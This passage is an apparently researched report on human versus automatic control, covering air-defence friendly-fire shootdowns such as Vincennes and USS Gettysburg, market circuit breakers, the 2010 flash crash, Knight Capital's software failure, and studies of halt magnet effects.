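| Height | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending towards the ship, to about 7,800 feet |
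| Speed | About 380 knots | Up to 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a civil airway 20 miles wide | Turning into an attack position |

The height error is the hardest to explain. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. The investigators suggested he might have confused its height with its range, which was falling. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Several sailors remembered a height of 7,800 feet. That figure was probably real, but the aircraft passed through that height about 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea.

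Rogers depended on spoken reports because his large displays couldn't show height. The officer advising him on air threats could have checked the height on his own console, but didn't. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

Rogers had more time than the Patriot crews. His ship detected the aircraft seven minutes before he decided to fire, and he knew of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. For most of that time he was also directing the gun battle. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

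Rogers also held off because nobody had detected a fighter's radar signals, although his commander had agreed that he could fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, provided that he warned it first. He turned the firing key about 80 seconds after the aircraft, flying at 380 knots, passed that point. He thought he couldn't wait much longer, because his missiles became less effective within 10 miles and an F-14 might carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. But the extra time made his information worse, because the false reports that the aircraft was descending came during those 80 seconds.

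Senior officers disagreed about how much those reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last one might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight at him and didn't answer warnings. Rogers had held fire despite that other evidence, then decided to fire within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, which favours Crist's view. But the aircraft was also nearing the 10-mile limit in those seconds, which could also have prompted him to fire.

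The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a person made matters worse, but it doesn't show that an automatic mode would have spared the airliner. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and standing orders were to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A preset rule to fire at any such track that came close and ignored warnings would have destroyed the airliner too, unless the rule also required a military IFF code or a descent.

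Fear of failing to fire when necessary contributed to this mistaken decision to fire. The crew of USS Stark had fired nothing when their ship was attacked in 1987, and the Navy then revised its rules to make clear that captains didn't have to wait to be shot at. The investigators list the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers's decision.

The Navy punished nobody. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary promised to change the Aegis displays and to test operators psychologically for combat.

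### Flight 752, 2020: firing without permission

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its forces expected retaliation. Bode and Watts include the shootdown among the air-defence failures in their study of human control.

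According to Iran's investigators, the crew had moved its launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like a missile approaching the city. The operator tried to contact his command centre, got no answer, and fired without the permission the rules required. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

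Canada and Ukraine rejected this account as incomplete. If it is broadly right, the crew was supposed to get approval before firing, but the launcher could fire without it.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024: faults the crew didn't know about

On Vincennes, the crew ignored accurate data. On the cruiser USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea, the crew believed that faulty systems were working.

Gettysburg was responsible for air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. As the aircraft returned, the crew mistook two F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired an interceptor at each.

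TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the first crew thought the missile was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The pilot of the second jet accelerated with one hand on the ejection handle, and the missile fired at that jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Everyone survived. Air Force Times adds that the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire, for reasons that aren't public.

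Two systems should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had worked badly for weeks and had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF also had several intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed old replies or failed to match replies with radar tracks, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working.

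A simple calculation shows why that mattered. Suppose that one unidentified track in ten is a missile, that missiles never answer an IFF query, and that a friendly aircraft fails to answer a working system 2 percent of the time. A track that doesn't answer then has about an 85 percent chance of being a missile:

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

If a fault hides half of all friendly replies, the 0.02 becomes 0.5 and the chance drops to about 18 percent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will be far too confident. These numbers are illustrative, but any serious fault would have a similar effect.

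An automatic safeguard may have failed for the same reason. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on the naval blog Station HYPO, Gettysburg's missile system automatically queries a target before launch and won't fire if it gets a valid encrypted reply. If that is correct, the system could block a launch the captain had ordered, but only if the IFF was working.

The ship's radar and its links with other units were also working poorly. The crew had reduced the radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A surveillance aircraft overhead had radar trouble too. Commanders had switched some of the strike aircraft to defensive patrols, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, and the night's air-defence plan hadn't reached every unit. Observers on Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew had labelled the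 two F/A-18s "unknown".

Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group, and its crew took no part in planning the attack on Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates didn't challenge the decision firmly enough. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

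The Navy's investigators found that the captain's decision was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They accepted that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it. But they thought he could have understood the equipment faults and his crew's lack of proficiency, and done something about both.

This is a stricter standard than the Navy applied to Rogers. In 1988, investigators called his decision prudent because it was reasonable given what his crew had told him. The Gettysburg investigators also asked what the captain could have found out. Rogers's decision would probably look worse by that standard, because the aircraft's true height was on a screen a few feet away.

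Gettysburg's crew also made little use of the chance to stop after the first shot. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles in about a minute, so even a quick order might not have helped the second aircraft. But nothing in the public account suggests that a cease-fire order protected the third.

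The Navy later found that the IFF problem also affected other ships. Officers told TWZ that it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown, and had introduced 15 training measures.

### Kuwait, 2026: three aircraft lost

CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and that all six crew members ejected safely.

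Many people took this to mean ground-based missiles. But The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the initial reports. TWZ could not confirm the story but considered it consistent with the damage to one of the aircraft.

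If the report is right, a pilot chose to fire, so a ground battery's automatic mode can't explain the error. The three losses may reflect one mistake, because a pilot who thought one aircraft was Iranian would probably have thought the same of the others with it. The danger from Iranian aircraft was real. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* reports that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to attack Al Udeid that same week.

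Neither government appears to have published final findings. As late as September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, could report only that the US Congressional Research Service listed the aircraft as lost to friendly fire. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that the US military is also still investigating the loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, which it has provisionally attributed to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

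### Similar causes, with and without automatic fire

The errors in which people chose to fire had much the same causes as the 2003 errors. This comparison excludes the Kuwait case because too little about it is public.

| | Patriot, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 | Flight 752, 2020 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Missing IFF replies, false missile tracks | A stray military IFF code | A misaligned launcher | IFF faults unknown to the crew |
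| Links between units | Poor, or repeating the same error | Little help from other ships | No contact with command | Data-link failures, incomplete plans |
| Expectation of attack | Iraqi missiles | Gun battle, warnings of an attack | American retaliation | Houthi missiles and drones |
| Time to decide | Seconds to about a minute | Under four minutes | About ten seconds, by an Iranian account | Not public |

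Lack of time only partly explains these errors. Rogers had several times as long to decide as the crew that shot down the Tornado, and still got the height, speed and identity of his target wrong. More time helps only if the crew uses it to get better information, and Rogers's crew mostly repeated and embellished what it already believed.

The table does not show an important difference in how the crews used their computers. The Patriot crews trusted the computer's labels too much, while the Vincennes crew paid too little attention to accurate measurements. Training crews to distrust the computer might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner.

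Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators need to understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions without over-trusting them. Gettysburg's crew clearly did not meet the first two. The third does not cover what went wrong on Vincennes, where the crew needed to scrutinise one another's reports and could best have done so by using the machine.

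### Do people or machines err more often?

These cases can't show whether people or machines make more errors, because no armed force has published how often its crews correctly held fire. If crews wrongly fired once, their error rate would be 50 percent if they had correctly held fire once, but 0.1 percent if they had done so 999 times. The public would know only about the shootdown in either case.

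Counting flights instead doesn't solve the problem. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control area in one week of July 1988, equivalent to about 92,000 a year. Losing one airliner in that many flights would be a much lower rate than Patriot's one aircraft in 20,500. But most of those airliners never came near a warship in battle, so the lower rate is weak evidence of the crews' judgement.

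Crews also tend to use automatic modes against ballistic missiles, which are usually easier to recognise, and to make the decision themselves when a target might be an aircraft. Crews could therefore make more errors than the machine even if they were better at judging any given target.

There is some evidence that crews show restraint. In the month before Vincennes shot down the airliner, American forces in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft, and shot none of them down. But a challenge is only a warning, and most of these encounters probably never came close to a launch.

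The frigate USS Sides offers a better comparison. It was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same airliner, and its crew had locked a fire-control radar onto the aircraft. The captain didn't know it was an airliner, but he judged that it was no threat because it wouldn't pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, nobody had detected a fighter's radar signals, and earlier flights had done nothing hostile. Two of his sailors recognised it as a regular civilian flight and recalled reporting this, but the officer they said they had told didn't remember hearing it.

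The captain of Sides had an easier decision than Rogers, since he wasn't in a gun battle and the aircraft wasn't flying towards him. He also had no order to fire. In 2003, the officers of Patriot's Alpha Battery were ordered to fire on what turned out to be a friendly F/A-18, but held fire. Their case is the most direct evidence that human judgement prevented a wrongful shot, although it rests on unnamed sources.

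## How do exchanges stop trading before people can react?

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. This rule, called a market circuit breaker, gives people time to work out what has happened, whereas Patriot's Alpha Battery had time to look again before firing by chance.

### The 1987 crash and the Brady report

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. President Reagan appointed a task force led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady to investigate.

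The Brady report of January 1988 attributed much of the selling to a few large institutions, including some that used portfolio insurance. Investors who use it sell stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, to limit losses on their shares. The further the market falls, the more they sell, which can push prices down again and lead to further selling.

The task force thought a planned halt would give brokers time to collect what their customers owed and check that everyone could pay. Investors would have time to think, and exchanges could publish how far sellers outnumbered buyers, which might attract people who wanted to buy cheaply. A halt would also show that a market can absorb only so much selling at once.

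The task force accepted that a halt can trap investors who want to sell and can interrupt hedging, the trades that protect against losses elsewhere. But disorder had already forced unplanned closures in parts of the market in October 1987. The task force wanted exchanges to agree on rules before the next crisis and to halt trading in shares, futures and options together. Exchanges introduced the first such halts in 1988, according to Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*.

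### Halting the whole market

The American rules now use the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out three thresholds, all relative to the previous day's close. If the index had closed at 7,000, they would work like this:

| Fall in the index | Index level | When the rule applies | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
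| 13% | 6,090 | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
| 20% | 5,600 | Any time in the trading day | Rest of the day |

The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day. Once trading resumes after a 7 percent halt, it continues until the index is down 13 percent, even if the index recovers and then falls back to 6,510. The 7 percent rule halted the market on four days in March 2020.

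Nobody has to approve a halt, but people can take part in the reopening. During a 15-minute halt, traders can enter, change and cancel many kinds of orders, but the exchange doesn't match them. It then reopens trading in each share with an auction, which finds a single price for the waiting orders. On the New York Stock Exchange, the firm responsible for orderly trading in a share, called its designated market maker, runs the auction. The firm normally does this by computer but can do it by hand if conditions require human judgement, in which case the halt may last longer than 15 minutes.

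On NYSE's two smaller listing exchanges, a computer reopens trading automatically. If the auction price falls outside a permitted range, the computer widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

Futures on the index halt only when the stock market does. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of CME Group, which runs the main American futures exchanges, if futures alone fall 7 percent, trading continues but nobody can sell below that limit. After a market-wide halt, futures resume in 10 minutes, at least five minutes before shares, with the limit widened to 13 percent.

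At night, when the stock market is closed, index futures can't move more than 7 percent either way. A move of more than 3.5 percent within an hour pauses trading in them for two minutes. If the futures are stuck at the 7 percent limit, trading in the related options stops. A manager at CME's command centre then reviews the price every 10 minutes and decides whether to reopen the options.

### Price bands on single shares

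A single share can collapse while the index hardly moves. American exchanges deal with this through Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents trades outside a band around the share's recent price. The limits are

reference price × (1 ± band)

The reference price is the average price over the last five minutes of trading. For shares above $3, the band extends 5 percent above and below the reference price for the largest companies, and 10 percent for most others. If a share in one of the largest companies has a reference price of $100, it can trade only between $95 and $105. The band is wider for cheaper shares. According to CertFuel, an exam-preparation site, the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day for the largest companies and for cheap shares in smaller companies.

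If the lowest offer to sell falls to $95, a 15-second clock starts. Trading at $95 can continue, and the clock stops if buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers withdraw them. If neither happens within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause in trading in it on all American exchanges.

If the highest bid has dropped below the band while the lowest offer is still inside it, sellers can't trade at that bid, and the countdown to an automatic pause doesn't start. Staff at the listing exchange may then declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. The exchange again reopens trading with an auction, and it can extend the pause if the orders still don't balance.

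### Pausing a cascade of stop orders

CME's fastest safeguard deals with stop orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level or to buy if it rises to one. Investors use them to limit losses, but one order can move the price enough to trigger another.

Suppose that at every price from $99 down there are stop orders to sell 100 contracts, while buyers at each price want only 60. When the price reaches $99, the stop orders release 100 contracts. Buyers take 60, and the other 40 go on sale at $98, where they set off another 100. Now 140 contracts are for sale to buyers who want 60, which leaves 80. After n steps, the number of unsold contracts is

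(100 − 60) × n

Computers can go through many steps of a selling cascade in less than a second, before new buyers arrive. If buyers wanted 100 contracts at each price, the cascade would never start. A pause therefore helps if it brings in more buyers.

A 2003 patent application for CME by Farrell, Krause and Chadid described a system to limit such price spikes. By 2010, the exchange was running a version called Stop Logic. CME Group's current list, *Market Integrity Controls*, includes Velocity Logic, which responds to any price move of a set size within a set time, whether or not stop orders caused it.

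CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a pause that stops trading in a whole group of contracts, such as stock-index futures, when the group's main contract moves too fast. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. When a timer runs out, the computer works out the price at which the waiting orders would match. If that price is within a new, wider range, trading resumes. Otherwise the timer starts again, up to a maximum number of rounds. Staff don't approve the pause, though they can intervene manually.

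People who aren't watching a screen could easily miss a Velocity Logic pause. In its answers to a survey published by FIA (2025), a futures industry association, CME says it announces these pauses only through its market data, while it also announces other halts by text message.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Pause | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20% | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Run the reopening auction by hand |
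| Limit Up-Limit Down | Offers or bids stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes, or longer | Declare a pause in some other cases |
| Velocity Logic | A futures price moves too far within a set time | Varies, in repeated rounds if necessary | Intervene manually |

### The flash crash, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets, investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their findings to 30 September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) prints an edited summary.

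Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., buy orders waiting in the E-Mini, the most heavily traded S&P 500 future, had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders begin selling contracts they have just bought, and the price falls about 3% |
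| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Buyers almost disappear, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Stop Logic pauses the E-Mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund company finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, sold through an algorithm. Each minute, it aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts that had traded in the minute before, whatever the price. The time it needed therefore depended only on how busy the market was:

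minutes needed = 75,000/(0.09 × contracts traded per minute)

The sale took about 20 minutes, which implies that the whole market was trading an average of about 42,000 contracts a minute. At a fifteenth of that volume, the sale would have taken five hours. An earlier sale of 75,000 contracts by the same company took more than five hours. In that sale, people entered some of the orders by hand, and the algorithms took account of price and time as well as volume.

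High volume was an unreliable sign that buyers were available. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts. They wanted to hold only a few thousand at a time, so they soon began selling to one another. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. They were passing the same contracts back and forth, but the algorithm counted every trade as volume and sold faster.

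By then, only $58 million of buy orders were waiting, less than 1 percent of the amount that morning. An official asked to approve a halt could have taken the last 15 seconds of the fall just to work out what was happening.

Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds without needing human approval. According to the investigators, selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause. Few people could have reassessed the market in that time, but computers could adjust their settings, and traders already at their screens could enter orders.

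The pause plausibly stopped the fall, since the price steadied as soon as trading resumed, but the price might have attracted buyers anyway. CME Group (2010) credited its own mechanism with the rally, which it had an obvious interest in doing. Other cases, including South Korea's halts in 2026, are better evidence of whether halts steady markets in general.

CME also defended the fund company, saying it had accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and had sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The second point agrees with the regulators' figures, which show that the company sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before 2:45 and the rest later.

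The 5 percent figure is less reassuring because total sales included the contracts high-frequency traders were passing back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors other than short-term traders sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The difference of 30,000 is smaller than the 35,000 the fund company sold, so its sales could account for the whole imbalance, though other investors might have behaved differently if it had not sold.

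### Why individual shares kept falling

The E-Mini was recovering by 2:46, but many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stood ready to buy them had their own systems that automatically paused trading when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether to resume.

That decision took time because they had to check whether the prices were real or a data error, how much they had already lost, and whether exchanges might later cancel some of the trades. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Firms that switched to trading by hand could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

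Each firm's pause was sensible, but the market stayed open after many buyers had stopped trading. Sell orders kept arriving, including stop orders from small investors. Some could be filled only at stub quotes, which were token prices, such as a penny, that market makers had entered because a rule required them to always quote a price. Other shares sold for as much as $100,000. But more than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

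According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash*, the New York Stock Exchange briefly stopped trading some shares while other exchanges carried on, which sent orders to those exchanges and added to the pressure there. The E-Mini pause avoided this problem because it stopped all trading in that contract.

The market-wide circuit breakers didn't help either, because the Dow didn't fall 10 percent, their lowest threshold at the time. According to JD Supra (2020), the present thresholds come from an SEC release of May 2012.

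That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. If an investor had sold at 55 percent below that level, the trade stood. Traders complained that they couldn't predict which trades would be cancelled, and the uncertainty had made some less willing to buy. *Controlling implied markets during a stop loss trigger*, a patent, describes the same problem. Until an exchange announces which trades it will cancel, traders don't know what they own, so they can't tell how much risk they are carrying.

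The regulators' first remedy, in June 2010, was a five-minute pause on all exchanges for any S&P 500 share that moved 10 percent within five minutes. The pause began only after the price had moved that far. Limit Up-Limit Down later replaced it, and can block a trade at a penny before it takes place. SIFMA (2020), a securities industry trade association, reports that the SEC also banned stub quotes in November 2010.

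### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to American exchanges. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

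The fault began with a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. It split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so it could stop when the order was complete. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to install the new code on one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

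When the market opened, the eighth server started running Power Peg again, and it kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

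From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the system's designers hadn't meant them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected unmatched trades from several sources.

Knight's monitoring tool relied entirely on people and gave no automatic alerts. It didn't display the limits staff were supposed to enforce, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While the system kept trading, technicians searched for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

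The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected it to the software that sent orders. If the position had grown steadily, it would have increased by

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion)/2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

An automatic limit would then have stopped the trading within a second. Even a limit of $200 million would have stopped it in under 90 seconds.

Knight's system was effectively in veto mode, since it kept trading unless somebody stopped it. The staff could have disconnected it without knowing what was wrong, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do so. They may have been reluctant to cut off customers, because the firm normally handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. But the faulty system usually accounted for only a little over 1 percent of that trading, so disconnecting it would have affected much less.

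Market-wide halts are a poor defence against this kind of error, because a firm can lose a great deal without moving the index. Price bands don't always stop it either. Knight's orders made up more than a fifth of the volume in 75 of the 154 stocks it traded and helped move their prices by over 5 percent, but a 10 percent band would have allowed many of those moves.

### Limits and kill switches for trading firms

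The SEC already had a rule against such failures when Knight's software went wrong. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have automatic controls that check orders before they reach the market. The controls must block orders with an unreasonable price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case under this rule.

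CME adds a check of its own. CME Group's *CME Globex Reference Guide* says that clearing members, the firms that guarantee other firms' trades, must set a credit limit for every firm that trades through them. In FIA's survey, CME explains how its computer calculates the amount a trading firm has used on the buying side of futures:

contracts used = waiting buy orders + contracts bought − contracts sold

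Suppose a firm has a limit of $10 million and each contract requires a deposit of $20,000. The firm has bought 450 contracts, sold 100, and has orders waiting to buy 100 more. Counting those orders, its net position is 450 contracts, which require $9 million in deposits. The exchange would accept an order to buy another 50 contracts but reject one for 60.

Counting orders that haven't traded yet is important when software can send thousands of them in a second. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but the limits didn't count those orders, so a group could commit itself to far more than its limit before any warning appeared.

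A kill switch lets a person stop a firm's trading in one step. CME's version blocks new orders in less than a second and cancels waiting ones, although the cancellations can take longer. Another CME tool automatically cancels many waiting orders if the firm's connection fails. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. The SEC's rule focuses on automatic limits instead.

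Automatic limits and kill switches cover different failures. An automatic limit works even if nobody has noticed the problem, but only if somebody has set it at a sensible level. A kill switch can stop behaviour that nobody anticipated when setting the limits, but a person has to notice the problem and decide to use the switch. Knight's staff were looking for a fault to repair, and even with a kill switch they might have hesitated to use it.

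### Why an exchange can afford a false alarm

A trading halt gives people time to decide. If a circuit breaker stops a market that would have recovered by itself, trading can resume 15 minutes later, so an exchange can set its thresholds low enough to catch most dangerous falls and accept some unnecessary halts. A Patriot crew can't pause an incoming target while checking whether it is a friendly aircraft, and if the crew launches an interceptor, it acts on a judgment that may be wrong.

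The exchange also avoids much of the problem of slow human approval. The computer stops trading within the short deadline, and people then have minutes to decide how to reopen. If they are slow, the halt lasts longer, but prices can't fall further on that exchange during the halt.

Halting trading can still cost investors money. Some need to sell before a payment falls due, and a fund may be unable to hedge against losses in another market that is still open. The 20 percent halt can keep them waiting until the next trading day.

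Stopping one firm carries a different risk, because the rest of the market keeps moving and a kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades. If a firm has bought shares and its computer is about to sell futures to offset the risk, blocking that sale leaves the firm exposed to any fall in the shares. Even if Knight had stopped after one minute, it would have held about $150 million in unwanted positions, assuming it built them up at the average rate, and somebody would still have had to decide how to close them.

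## Do automatic trading halts steady a falling market?

A short circuit develops the same way whether or not a relay is ready to trip, but traders know their exchange's rules and can act on them. If investors expect a halt when the market is down 7 percent, some may sell at 6 percent to avoid getting stuck with their shares. Their selling could push prices down to the threshold and cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

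The evidence for a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt, is strongest for China's market-wide halts of January 2016, which could close the market for the rest of the day. A large study of short halts in Europe found no such effect, and most research on the US halts of March 2020 suggests they did little harm and may have helped. The question is hard to settle because halts happen only on days when the market is already in trouble.

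### Why investors might sell early

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with a mathematical model. An earlier draft of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the mechanism in detail. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a share's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares, which magnifies both their gains and their losses.

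In the model, optimists borrow money to buy shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell a few shares each time prices drop. They can't sell once it closes, so an investor who put in $100 and borrowed another $100 would lose everything if the shares reopened at half the price. The optimists therefore sell shares to pay off all their loans by the time trading stops, and only the pessimists can buy those shares.

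In the model, the price is normally an average of the two groups' valuations of the share, weighted by their wealth. If optimists with 80 percent of the wealth value it at $100 and pessimists value it at $90, it trades at $98. When a halt begins, the price has to fall to the pessimists' $90, however little of the wealth they own. If the pessimists had half the wealth, the price would start at $95 and fall by $5 instead of $8. Halts can therefore disturb prices most when pessimists own little of the wealth.

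Investors anticipate this, so the price starts to adjust before the halt. Bad news that lowers both groups' valuations by 1 percent would normally lower the price by 1 percent. Near the threshold, the same news also makes a halt more likely, which moves the price towards the pessimists' valuation, so the price falls by more than 1 percent. Good news has the opposite effect, so prices become more volatile.

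The magnet effect is negligible when the market is far from the threshold and generally grows as the market approaches it. The effect disappears just before the threshold, when the price would almost certainly have reached it anyway. In the model, the halt also has the benefit of making extremely large price swings within a day less likely.

In the 2017 draft, halts leave investors worse off because they prevent people from trading to share risk. In the 2024 version, a halt does harm if it mostly stops people from passing risk to others more willing to bear it, but it can help if it mostly stops irrational speculation.

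In the draft's model, the market stays closed until the end of the trading period, so it describes a day-long closure better than a 15-minute pause. Investors have less reason to fear a short halt, since prices have less time to move against them while they can't trade.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how Chen's team tested the model on trades in E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As it got closer, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, large falls became more likely and trading volume increased. The test uses many days when the market approached a threshold without reaching it, so it doesn't depend on a handful of halts. But bad news can both push the market towards a threshold and make it more volatile, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the threshold was responsible.

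### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index reached both thresholds. After the 15-minute halt, its loss grew from 5 to 7 percent in seven minutes. On 7 January it reached both thresholds again, and the trading day lasted half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

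*Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) analysed more than 30 million observations from trading around these four halts. Prices tended to fall further as the market approached a threshold, even after the researchers allowed for the tendency of falling prices to keep falling. The effect was larger for the 7 percent threshold, as one would expect if investors mainly feared getting stuck for the rest of the day. However, all the observations come from two days in one market, so the sample is much smaller than it looks.

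The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by American exchanges with advice from trading firms. A 4.5 percent fall in the Dow stopped trading for 30 minutes. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the fall reached the second threshold of about 7 percent, and the market closed for the day. Many in the industry thought the prospect of an early close, the low thresholds and the small gap between them might have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent the following year.

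### Short halts and the crash of March 2020

European exchanges often pause trading in a single share briefly when its price moves too far. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 of these pauses on two major European trading venues and found that near the threshold, trading became slower and less aggressive, and falling prices began to recover. This is the opposite of a magnet effect, in which prices move faster towards the threshold as a halt gets closer.

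Some of the thresholds in Clapham's sample were public and others were secret. Traders can't rush to trade before the price reaches a threshold they don't know, so a magnet effect should have appeared mainly at the public ones. Clapham found the same slowdown at both kinds. This is good evidence that short, predictable pauses in single shares don't cause a rush to sell, though it may not apply to a halt that traps investors in every share at once.

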